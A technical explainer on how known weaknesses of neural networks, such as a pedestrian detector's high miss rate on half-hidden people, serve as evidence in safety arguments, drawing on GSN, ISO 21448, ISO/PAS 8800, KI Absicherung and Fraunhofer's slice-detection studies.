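# Known weaknesses of neural networks as evidence in safety arguments

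## What a weak slice is and what it does to a safety argument

A safety argument is a structured set of claims that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use, with the reasoning and evidence for each claim. Engineers also call it a safety case or an assurance case. In many industries a developer has to write one before a system goes into service, and an assessor outside the development team then judges whether it is sufficient.

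Neural networks fit awkwardly into such arguments. A network learns from examples instead of following rules that an engineer wrote, so its developers judge it largely by counting its errors on a big set of labelled inputs. The resulting average can hide a recognisable kind of input on which the network does far worse. For example, a pedestrian detector might do well overall but badly on people who are half hidden behind parked cars. Discovering this weakness counts against the detector, but the discovery also comes from the kind of search that an assessor hopes the developers carried out, so it is not obvious how the argument should treat it.

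### The parts of the argument

Many engineers draw their safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines the symbols. A rectangle holds a claim, called a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which briefly describes the reasoning that links a claim to the smaller claims beneath it. A circle holds a solution, which is a pointer to evidence. Other symbols record a claim's context and unsupported assumptions. Each line between symbols represents an assertion that what stands below is sufficient to establish what stands above.

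Here is a small invented argument, in words, for an emergency brake that relies on a camera and a neural network to detect pedestrians.

- Claim: the brake is acceptably safe on city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and by night.
  - Reasoning: take each hazard in turn, on the assumption that the developers have identified every credible one.
  - Claim, for one hazard: the brake fails to stop for a pedestrian only very rarely.
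    - Claim: the detector misses at most 3% of pedestrians. Evidence: a test on 10,000 pedestrians.
    - Claim: the detector misses at most 5% of any group of pedestrians that the car will foreseeably meet. Evidence: the same test, broken down by age and time of day.
    - Claim: a single miss seldom matters, because the detector gets three camera frames in which to see the person. Evidence: a calculation from the average miss rate.

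The phrase about city streets, speed and time of day describes the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, includes among these conditions restrictions on environment, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. Every claim in the list can hold only inside those conditions.

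A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in the argument. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds in their template arguments for autonomous systems. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to stop relying on the support for the claim, which may still be true. GSN marks a challenge with a dashed arrow and whatever the challenge defeats with a cross. SCSC warns users to choose the target of the arrow carefully, because it is easy to challenge valid evidence when the fault lies in what was inferred from it.

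Deciding where to aim a defeater and how much weight to give it takes judgement, and experts differ. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2025) compares the scores that two reviewers gave to machine-written defeaters for two industrial safety arguments. The reviewers' agreement never rose above 0.442 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. On why a defeater mattered to a cruise-control system, they agreed slightly less than they would have by chance.

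### Slices and systematic weaknesses

Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, give the definitions in a form that is easy to compute. Score each pedestrian i in the test set D with an error eᵢ, which is 1 if the detector missed the person and 0 otherwise. A slice S is a subset of D, and its error rate is the average of eᵢ over S:

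error rate of S = (1/|S|) × Σ eᵢ, summed over the members of S.

A systematic weakness is a slice whose error rate is markedly worse than the average over all of D.

Taken literally, this definition is too easy to satisfy. A slice containing all the missed pedestrians, and no others, has an error rate of 100%, but nobody learns anything from it. The slice also needs a description, such as "more than half hidden", that somebody could apply to a new pedestrian without knowing whether the detector missed them. Such descriptions draw on metadata, the labels that record what an input shows. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue for taking the labels from the ODD, because safety engineers can then connect a weak slice to the conditions they already reason about, and developers know what kind of extra training data to collect. Most image collections lack such labels, so software that searches for weak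 slices automatically has to supply them or do without.

### One finding and four claims

Suppose that the developers of the emergency brake go back to their test set and label how much of each pedestrian is visible. They get this:

| Pedestrians | Number | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| More than half hidden | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| The rest | 9,500 | 100 | about 1.05% |

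The slice contains a twentieth of the pedestrians but half of the misses. Its miss rate is 20%, and its 500 people are enough to rule out bad luck as the explanation. If the developers chose the slice before they looked at the errors, a standard 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 17% to 24%. With 4 misses among 20 people, the rate would be the same, but the interval would run from 8% to 42%.

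This slice is a rebutting defeater because it shows that the claim that no foreseeable group has a miss rate above 5% is false. People step out from behind parked cars on city streets, so the slice is inside the ODD, and its 20% miss rate is four times the limit. The breakdown by age and time of day that used to support the claim may be entirely correct, but it did not include visibility.

The claim about the 3% average is better supported. The test was sound, and the detector still missed 200 of 10,000 pedestrians, or 2%. But the claim is about pedestrians on the street, where the average depends on how many are half hidden. If their share is s, the overall miss rate is 20% × s + 1.05% × (1 − s), which exceeds 3% once s passes about 10%. In the test set s was 5%. A street lined with delivery vans could easily have more. The claim therefore depends on the mix of pedestrians in the test resembling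 the mix in use, and nobody had written that condition down.

The finding most weakens the calculation about three camera frames, although no measurement directly contradicts it. With a miss rate of 2% per frame and independent misses, the chance of missing someone in all three frames is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. For a half-hidden pedestrian it is 0.2³, or 8 in a thousand. Averaged over everyone in the test set, the chance is about 400 in a million, fifty times the original figure, although the average miss rate is still 2%. Even this figure is too low, because a person who is half hidden in one frame will probably be half hidden in the next. The finding undercuts the inference from the average miss rate to the three-frame result, so in GSN the cross goes on the line between them and the test result remains as evidence.

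The finding removes part of the support for the top claim, so the developers have to replace that support or narrow the claim. It does not prove that the brake is unsafe. The car may have a radar that picks up half-hidden people, or the misses may occur mostly at distances where there is plenty of time left. Claims about other hazards, such as braking hard for no reason, are unaffected.

### Known and unknown, hazardous or not

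The detector in this example has no fault in the usual engineering sense, because its hardware works and its software runs as written. For road vehicles, the standard on hazards of this sort is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as SOTIF. It complements ISO 26262, the older series of standards on faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers "functional insufficiencies", which are either performance insufficiencies or incomplete specifications. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the limited range of a front radar as an example of a performance insufficiency. The detector's weakness on half-hidden pedestrians could be either kind, depending on whether anybody had required it to find them.

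The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know of the scenario and whether it causes hazardous behaviour. Area 2 contains the known hazardous scenarios and area 3 the unknown hazardous ones. The other two areas contain the known and unknown scenarios in which the vehicle behaves safely.

Before anyone labelled visibility, the scenario of the pedestrian stepping out from behind a van belonged to area 3. The finding moves it to area 2. This doesn't make the car any safer, but the developers can now work on the problem, and if they change the system successfully, the scenario joins the known scenarios that are not hazardous. Some weak slices never pass through area 2. A detector may perform poorly on people 80 metres away but still detect every one of them long before the car has to brake. The vehicle then behaves safely despite the weak slice,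 and finding the slice changes only what the developers know.

A shrinking area 3 does not necessarily mean that risk is falling. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, point out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it and not their risk, which also depends on how often they occur and how badly they end. The total number of hazardous scenarios is also unknown, so a developer who has found ten weak slices cannot work out from that number alone how many are left. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, found that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for measuring the size of the hazardous set.

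ISO 21448 therefore requires different evidence for known and unknown hazardous scenarios. As Reichenbächer and colleagues summarise it, developers must explicitly evaluate the risk of known scenarios and show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. Before release, they must also set up a process for monitoring vehicles in the field, since a scenario may be discovered only after the cars are on the road.

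### What developers can do with a finding

The weakness on half-hidden pedestrians can serve in the safety argument as evidence against a performance claim, as the reason for a repair or a restriction, as a number in a risk estimate, or as a record of the search for weaknesses. Each use needs support beyond the finding itself.

A weak slice can count against a performance claim, as it did against the 5% limit. To use it this way, the developers need to show that the slice falls within the scope of the claim, that the visibility labels are right, and that the slice is large enough to give a reliable miss rate. They do not need to know why the detector fails. Even if it misses half-hidden pedestrians because they tend to be in shadow, its miss rate for them is still 20%.

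The cause of a weak slice matters when developers try to repair it. Collecting thousands of pictures of half-hidden people in bright sunlight will not fix the weakness if the cause was shadow. Any repair produces a new network, which developers have to test on pedestrians from the slice that they did not use for the repair, and again on all other pedestrians. Suppose the retrained detector misses 25 of 500 half-hidden people and 200 of the other 9,500. Its miss rate is now 5% in the slice and 2.25% overall, so it meets both limits. But it misses twice as many of the other pedestrians as before, and those new misses may form another weak slice.

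Developers can restrict the system instead. ISO lists functional restrictions and handing control back to the driver alongside modifying the system. Darkness is easy to exclude from an ODD because a car can detect it. Excluding half-hidden pedestrians is harder, because the car would have to see them to know that the restriction applied. The developers might use a runtime monitor (a component that watches for problems during operation and triggers a safe reaction) to detect parked vehicles and slow the car down beside them. They would then need evidence that the monitor works, that the lower speed prevents a collision, and that most half-hidden pedestrians appear beside parked vehicles.

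A finding can also feed an estimate of residual risk, the risk that remains after all the safety measures. The contribution of one slice is roughly

probability of meeting the slice × miss rate in the slice × probability of harm after a miss,

with a further weight for how severe the harm is. The test supplies only the middle term. For the first the developers need an operational profile, the probability with which each kind of input occurs in real use, and a test set is a poor guide to that if somebody assembled it to be varied. The last term can change the picture completely. Suppose that 1 miss in 10 ends in a collision when the pedestrian is half hidden, and 1 in 100 when the pedestrian is in plain view. At the test set's proportions the slice then accounts for half of the misses and about 91% of the collisions. The result still needs something to stand against, an acceptance criterion,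 for which ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the draft of the standard, gives a maximum number of incidents per hour as an example.

Finally, developers can present the finding as a record of how hard they searched. Bloomfield and colleagues list insufficient test coverage among the common sources of doubt about a safety argument, and ISO/PAS 8800, a newer ISO document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, adds to the pressure on developers to show that their data are complete. A list of weak slices partly answers that doubt, and does so better than an average alone. To judge what the search could have found, the assessor needs to know which labels it used, the smallest slice it could detect, and how it performed on deliberately planted weaknesses. A search over visibility, age and time of day will not find a weakness on wheelchair users if no label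 marks them. An assessor cannot tell from an empty list alone whether the detector is good or the search was bad.

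## Pedestrian detection for automated driving: the KI Absicherung project and ISO/PAS 8800

KI Absicherung (roughly, "safeguarding AI") was a German research project that ran from July 2019 to June 2022. Its partners trained pedestrian detectors to work out what a safety argument for one might look like. Volkswagen led the 24 partners, with the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS as co-lead. The budget was €41 million, according to Hüger (2021), in *Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving*, and the German economics ministry contributed €19.2 million of it.

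Machine-learning researchers already had many methods for improving a network and many metrics for scoring it, and safety engineers had procedures for deriving requirements from hazards. The project set out to connect the metrics to the requirements, because safety engineers could not tell from a better score which requirement it helped to meet.

### The detector and the argument around it

In the project's design, a camera supplies an image, software prepares it, and a neural network marks the pedestrians. A post-processing step cleans up the network's output, and another component checks whether the result is plausible. The partners built several versions of the network. Opel's version drew a two-dimensional box around each person, BMW's drew a three-dimensional one, and Intel's labelled each pixel of the image.

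*Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023) describes the task as single-frame detection, so the network judges each image on its own. A claim about three frames in a row, like the one that the half-hidden pedestrians undermined in the previous section, therefore concerns the whole chain of components, and tests of the network alone cannot establish it.

The project built its safety argument both top-down and bottom-up. Engineers first specified the ODD, the function and the system architecture, then analysed the hazards and derived safety goals and requirements from them. For the bottom-up part, researchers started from "DNN-specific safety concerns", which are general weaknesses of deep neural networks that might make a system unsafe. Schwalbe's list includes unreliable confidence scores, sensitivity to small changes in the image, wrong labels, unrepresentative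 data, and unknown behaviour in rare critical situations. The researchers looked for a metric to measure each concern and a method to reduce it, and Hüger counts about 80 methods.

Method developers worked in small teams, each with one colleague responsible for safety and another responsible for testing. Each team produced a metric, a test strategy and a small piece of GSN that could fit into the full argument.

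### One branch, from a collision to a test result

Hüger outlines one such piece for brittleness, the tendency of a network's output to change a lot when the image changes a little. With the hazard for a pedestrian detector at the top, the branch looks like this:

- Hazard: the car hits a pedestrian whom the detector missed.
- Safety goal: the car avoids collisions with pedestrians inside its ODD.
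- Insufficiency of the network: it is brittle.
- Requirement on the network: it keeps up its performance under reasonable perturbations of the image.
- Metric: performance on corrupted images.
- Measure: a training method called AugMix, which shows the network blends of altered copies of each image.
- Evidence: the effect of the measure on the metric.

The requirement in this branch depends on the ODD. Engineers use the ODD, the data and the camera's specifications to work out which perturbations are reasonable. The test should include foggy images if the ODD includes fog, but a poor result on snowy images does not count against the claim if the ODD excludes snow. In Hüger's outline, AugMix is evaluated on 14 kinds of realistic corruption that the network did not see in training. This is sensible, because good results on artificial fog are weak evidence of robustness if the network was trained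 on it.

The last step is weaker than it looks because a measure can be effective and still not improve the network enough to meet the safety goal. Suppose a detector finds 90% of pedestrians in clear images and 60% in fog, and AugMix raises the fog figure to 75%. AugMix has worked, but the detector meets the requirement only if 75% is enough. Hüger's outline gives no required value and no results.

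A weak slice fits the same branch. Here the insufficiency is poor generalisation to half-hidden people, the metric is the miss rate by visibility, and the measure might be extra training images. The evidence is the new miss rate on pedestrians that the developers did not use in the repair. Schwalbe's conditions for valid evidence of a performance claim include statistical significance, representative test data and sound assumptions about the environment. The 500 half-hidden pedestrians from the previous section are easily enough for statistical significance, but it is much harder to show that they represent the half-hidden people on real streets.

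### Burton's four categories of evidence

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, sorts evidence by its place in a chain of cause and effect. For example, a gap in the training data leaves an insufficiency in the network. Certain inputs, called triggering conditions, expose the insufficiency and produce a wrong output, which becomes a system failure if no later component catches it.

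Burton first writes the safety requirement as a contract. For every input i that satisfies the assumptions A about the ODD and the rest of the system, the output of the system M must satisfy the guarantees G:

for all i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)).

No realistic network achieves this for every input, so Burton replaces the contract with a probability:

P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ AC.

Here AC is the acceptance criterion, and each input is weighted by how often it occurs in the ODD. Nobody knows these frequencies exactly for a city street, so developers measure a failure rate λ, the number of failures divided by the number of test inputs, and check whether 1 − λ reaches AC. This treats every test input as equally likely, so the test set should contain each kind of input in the same proportion as the ODD.

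Category 1 is this direct measurement of the failure rate. It misleads when half-hidden people are more common on the street than in the test set, as the previous section showed.

Category 2 covers the evaluation of particular insufficiencies, including the discovery of a weak slice. Burton includes the distribution of errors over the inputs, the network's handling of every relevant class of input, and its robustness to small changes. For each property k, developers compare a measurement Eₖ with a validation target VTₖ. In the half-hidden slice, the detection rate is 80%, below the safety argument's target of 95%. If every measurement reaches its target, developers infer that 1 − λ ≥ AC. Burton calls this inference a "leap of faith" that good evidence should make as small as possible.

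The inference fails if the detector misses any target on the list, but it can also fail when the detector meets them all, because the list may leave something out. For example, the detector had passed every breakdown in its argument before anyone labelled visibility.

Category 3 covers measures during operation, such as comparing the camera's output with radar. The metric for these measures is diagnostic coverage, the share of the network's errors that the measure catches. To bring the effective miss rate for half-hidden people from 20% down to 5%, the radar would have to catch three quarters of those misses. Average coverage over all pedestrians is not enough to establish this. If the radar catches 90 of 100 misses of people in plain view but only 40 of 100 misses of half-hidden people, its overall coverage is 65%, and the car still misses 12% of half-hidden people. Burton therefore wants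 developers to argue the effectiveness of such measures separately for each class of error.

Category 4 covers design-time measures, such as choosing different training data or narrowing the ODD. Developers can use a weak slice to decide what data to collect or what to exclude from the ODD. In Burton's example analysis of a pedestrian detector, the remedy for misses caused by poor generalisation is a balanced training set, measured by how well the data cover a model of the ODD. The data could score perfectly on this metric while the network still misses half-hidden people, so developers have to return to the measurements in categories 1 and 2 to find out whether the remedy worked.

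### Doubt about context, evidence and inference

Even a complete set of measurements does not settle how far an assessor should trust the argument built on them. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) examines uncertainty in the context that an argument assumes, in its evidence, and in the inferences that connect the evidence to its claims. The paper applies this analysis to an example argument for a neural network, based on claims about the network's requirements, data, design, measured performance and supervision in use.

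The weak slice undermines the claim about measured performance, but it supports another claim in the same argument. Burton and Herd include, under requirements, the claim that developers know the network's performance limitations well enough for the rest of the system to compensate for them. A clearly described slice with a reliable miss rate is the evidence needed to support that claim. Knowing that the detector misses 20% of half-hidden people, rather than only that it misses 2% on average, lets an engineer specify a radar or a lower speed.

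Uncertainty about context starts with what counts as a "pedestrian". For example, the requirement may or may not cover a person whose head is all that is visible above a parked car. Burton and Herd treat this incomplete understanding as a source of potentially severe uncertainty. One of their remedies is to require the system to detect all obstacles, human or not, so that less depends on the definition.

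The evidence for the 20% miss rate depends on the labels. Burton and Herd warn that manual labelling can have a high error rate, and that the errors may affect some classes of input more than others. In this example, human labellers are most likely to overlook people who are almost completely hidden. If those people are missing from the test set, the true miss rate is probably above 20%. Synthetic images, which KI Absicherung also used, reduce this problem because the software that draws the pedestrians can record their positions. But then somebody has to show that the synthetic pedestrians resemble real ones closely enough.

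To assess the inference in a safety argument, Burton and Herd ask whether the properties that developers measure, such as the miss rate in single images, are the ones that ensure the safety requirements are met. They recommend checking this with a systematic safety analysis informed by test results.

They also grade uncertainty on four levels, taken from earlier work on probability. The first two concern random variation and statistical confidence, which the interval from 17% to 24% covers for the weak slice. The third concerns whether the evidence is complete and relevant, for instance whether the half-hidden people in the test resemble those on the street. The fourth concerns whether anyone understands the structure that produces the failures, including whether visibility is the right factor to examine. Ten times as many test images from the same source would narrow the interval but would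 not reduce the uncertainty on the third and fourth levels.

Burton and Herd apply the same questions to out-of-distribution detection, which monitors for inputs unlike the training data at runtime, and find doubt in all three places. Engineers cannot define an unfamiliar input without first defining a familiar one, unfamiliar inputs are too rare to test thoroughly, and it is unclear how many failures they cause. The monitor may also miss a weak slice, such as half-hidden people. If such people are common in the training data, the monitor would not be expected to flag them, even though the network is known to fail on them.

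Part of their solution is to make the task easier. If developers cannot gather convincing evidence, they should restrict the conditions of use or renegotiate the requirements with the builder of the complete system, which includes disclosing the network's remaining weaknesses.

### A proof that a repair works

An earlier study went further and tried to prove that a repair for one known weakness, imprecise bounding boxes, was sufficient. A detector may find a pedestrian but draw the box slightly in the wrong place. If the car's planning software treats everything outside the box as free road, the car could hit any part of the person that the box doesn't cover.

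Researchers usually score a predicted box by its intersection over union (IoU) with the labelled box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, show that a higher IoU is not necessarily safer. A box that cuts off part of a person can score above 0.5, while a much larger box that contains the whole person can score below 0.5. A car that stays out of the predicted box could still hit the person in the first case, but not in the second. Cheng et al. therefore call a detection safe if the predicted box contains the whole labelled box.

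Developers add a post-processor that enlarges the network's predicted boxes instead of retraining the network. They go through the training images, measure how much each box would have to grow to contain its label, and keep the largest factor for width and the largest for height. In the study's small illustration, three boxes need their widths multiplied by 1.9, 1.8 and 1.0 and their heights by 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0. The post-processor then makes every box 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high.

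The claim to be proved, G1, is that inside the ODD the enlarged boxes always cover the pedestrians. Cheng and colleagues first draw the argument in GSN with two supports:

- E1: the training data are a faithful approximation of the ODD.
- E2: in the training data, the enlarged boxes always cover the labels.

This looks reasonable on paper. But when they translate it into logic, G1 does not follow, and they have to add two more statements:

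- E3: in the training data, each label contains the actual pedestrian.
- E4: if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

With these additions, the proof succeeds in PVS, a mechanical proof checker. E2, E3 and E4 together establish that the enlarged boxes cover the pedestrians in the training images, and E1 extends that result to the ODD.

E4 is a trivial fact that the program needs to reason about areas, but E3 is a real condition on the data that people can easily get wrong. For example, a label drawn around only the visible half of a person does not contain the whole person. An assessor looking at the original diagram might have accepted E1 and E2 with complete confidence and therefore believed G1. Cheng and colleagues point out that some methods for combining confidence scores would also wrongly give G1 a confidence of 100%. They conclude that such a score is at best an upper bound.

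The proof depends above all on E1, which Cheng and colleagues call "extremely strong". In its formal version, any relation between the network's output and the image that holds throughout the training data also holds throughout the ODD. No real data set satisfies this. For example, the pedestrians in every training image are in exactly the same positions as in some training image, namely itself, so by E1 the pedestrians in every image the car records would also have to match those in some training image. The proof of G1 needs E1 only to guarantee that if the network's boxes cover every pedestrian in the training data, they will also do so on the road. But the proof assumes this step, which is the one an assessor would most want to see justified. Cheng and colleagues leave a weaker, measurable version of E1 to future work.

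The post-processor also doesn't help when the network misses a pedestrian entirely, because there is no box to enlarge. A single missed person in the training data makes E2 false. Cheng and colleagues start from a hazard involving pedestrians in full view within a certain distance, so their argument doesn't cover the half-hidden people.

A follow-up by Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, removes the need to learn the enlargement from training data. It assumes instead that the IoU of every detection is at least some number α. In the worst case, the predicted box has the same height as the label, lines up with one of its sides, and covers only a fraction α of its width l. The box grows around its centre, so its half-width of αl/2 has to increase by the whole missing stretch, (1 − α)l. The required factor is

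k = (αl/2 + (1 − α)l) / (αl/2) = (2 − α)/α.

For α = 0.5 this gives an enlargement factor of k = 3, and for α = 0.9 about 1.22. Schuster and colleagues compared these with the factors that a detector needed for cars in images from a driving simulator. At α = 0.5 the largest measured factor was 2.26 and the average was 1.08. Tripling the width of every box will often leave a car no path through ordinary traffic. The enlargement can be smaller if the planner already keeps some distance from each box. For cars and an IoU of at least 0.9, a buffer of 82 cm on each side makes the enlargement unnecessary.

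The new proof still requires evidence that the IoU never drops below α, though only for objects that the network detects. The proof would fail if the bounding boxes were unusually inaccurate for some subset of pedestrians. The two proofs give an assessor a precise list of conditions to check, most of which concern data.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and the missing target values

ISO published guidance for such arguments in 2024 as ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before it has a full international standard. Developers use it together with ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers functional insufficiencies. Burton and Herd, writing while ISO/PAS 8800 was still in preparation, say it is based on the approach of ISO 21448.

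ISO/PAS 8800 covers the whole life of an AI system. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI system from those for the vehicle, specify and check the data, analyse how the system's errors could violate the requirements, verify the trained system, and combine the results in an assurance argument. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes this lifecycle as an extension of the V-model of ISO 26262, in which engineers refine requirements from the vehicle down to its components and then test from the components back up to the vehicle. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that attention shifts from how engineers implement the software to data and tools.

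For the half-hidden pedestrians, this would mean a requirement that mentions visibility, data with enough correctly labelled examples of such pedestrians, and an analysis of whether missing them could lead to a collision. After any repair, the developers would test again, and their argument would have to explain why the remaining misses are tolerable.

It would also need a number for "tolerable", which ISO/PAS 8800 does little to help set. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* says that the standard assumes engineers have already broken down the vehicle's risk criterion into target metrics and error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that no such breakdown exists for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions but can ask the driver to take over. Burton's example criterion for pedestrian detection also leaves its numbers open. It requires the system to detect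 each pedestrian in the critical range within N images, at a rate sufficient to avoid collisions, but developers have to supply the range, N and the rate.

A calculation with invented figures shows why this is difficult. Suppose the limit for the vehicle is one collision with a half-hidden pedestrian in 10 million hours of driving. The car meets such a pedestrian once in 100 hours and hits 1 in 10 of those the detector misses in three successive frames. The detector may then miss 1 half-hidden pedestrian in 10,000 in all three frames. If misses in successive frames are independent, the detector can miss 4.6% per frame, because 0.046³ is about 1 in 10,000. If a pedestrian missed in the first frame is always missed in the next two, it can miss only 0.01% per frame. The 5% limit in the imaginary safety argument would be slightly too high in the first case and 500 times too high in the second.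 Engineers therefore cannot derive the network's target from the vehicle's limit until they know how the network's errors cluster in time.

Published applications of ISO/PAS 8800 now extend beyond cameras. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies it to a network that estimates a battery's remaining charge. The paper treats ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 as sufficient for that system, but adds that a system with complex sensors also needs ISO 21448. A pedestrian detector would therefore fall under all three. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) considers language models in cars. It builds a GSN argument about delayed steering and finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for such models.

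The application closest to pedestrian detection is driver assistance. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) examine a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If its perception component wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the driver may let go just when the car needs steering. Under ISO 26262, they rate this hazard "QM", meaning ordinary quality management is enough, because the driver remains responsible for the car. Their analysis under ISO 21448 nevertheless finds that severe injuries are possible and calls for an assessment of the residual risk.

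Developers who search for weak slices only in components rated above QM would therefore overlook this one, and could miss, for example, that it fails mainly on worn lane markings at dusk. Abbaspour and colleagues assume, for the sake of discussion, that the residual risk exceeds the acceptance criterion, and they add a requirement for diverse sensing to confirm that the car is within its ODD. A developer with a real car would have to estimate the risk and set a limit instead.

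## Finding weak slices and testing their cause: two Fraunhofer studies

The developers found the weakness on half-hidden pedestrians because they had labelled how much of each person was visible. Adding such labels by hand for every condition in an ODD is slow and expensive. Researchers at Fraunhofer IAIS, which co-led KI Absicherung, have published a method that produces the labels automatically and searches them for weak slices, and another that tests whether the attribute that names a slice causes the poor performance. Both methods come from safe.trAIn, a German project on a driverless regional train whose safety case has its own section below.

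### From the ODD to a ranked list of slices

Gannamaneni and colleagues call the search method the Systematic Weakness Detector. It needs only a set of test images and a record of which objects the network got wrong, without access to the network's internals. It has four steps.

1. Engineers choose attributes from the ODD. For pedestrians, the study uses age, gender, skin colour, clothing colour, size and whether the picture is blurry.
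2. CLIP, a model trained on pictures and text together, labels each object. It turns pictures and sentences into lists of numbers, so that a picture ends up close to the sentences that describe it. The software compares a cropped picture of a pedestrian with a sentence for "young" and one for "adult", and keeps the closer label.
3. SliceLine, a search algorithm for tables of data, goes through the labels. It forms a slice for every single label and every pair of labels, drops any slice smaller than 1% of the data, and ranks the rest.
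4. The software corrects each error rate for CLIP's mistakes, runs SliceLine again on the corrected rates, and merges the two rankings.

SliceLine's ranking balances how bad a slice is against how big it is:

score(S) = α × (error rate of S − average error rate) / average error rate − (1 − α) × (|D| − |S|) / |S|.

Here |S| is the number of objects in the slice, |D| is the number in the whole test set, and α is 0.95 in the study. The slice of 500 half-hidden pedestrians, with a 20% miss rate against an average of 2%, scores 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 19 = 7.6. A slice of 100 people with a 25% miss rate scores about 6.0, so it ranks lower because it is smaller, although the detector does worse on it. This matters to an assessor who cares most about the group with the highest miss rate.

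### Correcting for wrong labels

CLIP's mistakes tend to hide a weakness. If a quarter of the people labelled "young" are really adults whom the network detects easily, the slice looks better than it is. Gannamaneni and colleagues therefore estimate the true error rate from the observed ones:

p(e|S) = [p(e|C) × p_¬C − p(e|¬C) × (1 − p_C)] / (p_C + p_¬C − 1).

- S is the slice of objects that truly have the attribute, and p(e|S) is the network's error rate on them, which nobody has measured.
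- C is the group of objects that CLIP labels as having the attribute, and ¬C is the group that it labels as lacking it.
- p(e|C) and p(e|¬C) are the observed error rates in those two groups.
- p_C is the precision of the label, the share of C that truly has the attribute. In the same way, p_¬C is the share of ¬C that truly lacks it.

Suppose that the network fails on 30% of the objects inside the labelled slice and 6% of those outside it, and that the two precisions are 0.70 and 0.95. The corrected error rate is

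(0.30 × 0.95 − 0.06 × 0.30) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.267 / 0.65 ≈ 0.41.

The formula solves two equations for two unknowns, the error rates of true members and non-members. The observed 30% error rate comes from a group of 70% true members and 30% non-members, and the observed 6% comes from a group of 5% true members and 95% non-members. The solution is about 41% for members and 4% for non-members. Dividing the observed gap of 24 percentage points by the denominator, 0.65, gives a corrected gap of 37 points. If the denominator is close to zero, the labels barely separate the two groups, and the software discards the slice.

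All this assumes that the network fails equally often on true members that CLIP labelled correctly and on those CLIP overlooked, and likewise for non-members. Suppose the test set has 10,000 objects and CLIP puts 1,000 of them in the slice. Then 700 of those are true members, but another 450 are among the 9,000 outside, so CLIP has overlooked 39% of the slice. The network made 300 errors inside the labelled group and 540 outside it. Without this assumption of independence, these counts don't determine how many errors fell on true members, and the slice's true error rate could be anything from 0 to 65%.

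The extremes are implausible, but a moderate violation is likely, because the conditions that confuse CLIP may also confuse a pedestrian detector. *Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta-data Generation in AD Datasets* (Gannamaneni, Sadaghiani and colleagues, 2023) found that CLIP labelled portraits of faces well but did worse on pedestrians in street scenes, where people are often in odd poses, badly lit or partly hidden. The full version of the correction has extra terms for such a dependence, but the Systematic Weakness Detector leaves them out because estimating them takes a lot of human labelling, particularly for pairs of attributes.

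The correction worked well in a first test on an artificial table of 200,000 rows with nine two-valued attributes. The table allows 162 slices of one or two attributes, about 30 of which were weak. With accurate labels, the search found nearly all the weak slices with or without the correction. When label precision fell to between 10% and 40% for some attributes, the uncorrected search found only a few, while the merged ranking recovered most of them along with some false alarms. But the researchers built the table without correlations between its columns, so the test did not cover cases where the network and CLIP fail on the same objects.

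### Hats in CelebA

CelebA contains 202,599 pictures of celebrities' faces. People had already labelled them with 40 attributes, so the researchers could compare CLIP's labels with reliable ones. They tested an image classifier on the pictures and counted any top answer other than "person" as an error. Its accuracy was 94.44%. The wrong answers included "artifact" and "pompadour", a hairstyle that the classifier's list of categories puts on the same level as "person".

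All seven top-ranked slices involved hats, probably because the classifier treated the hat as the main object and answered "artifact". The error rates below measure how well the correction worked.

| Slice | With CLIP's labels | After correction | With human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |
| Hat, not smiling | 36% | 60% | 45% |
| Hat, female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Hat, young | 34% | 54% | 50% |
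| Hat, no eyeglasses | 33% | 54% | 45% |
| Hat, no goatee | 33% | 53% | 46% |
| Hat, not bald | 32% | 51% | 44% |

The seven slices include the six that SliceLine ranks highest when it uses the human labels, so the method succeeded at finding the right slices. Without the correction, the top slice was people with hats and pale skin. The quality check removed this false lead because CLIP is poor at recognising pale skin.

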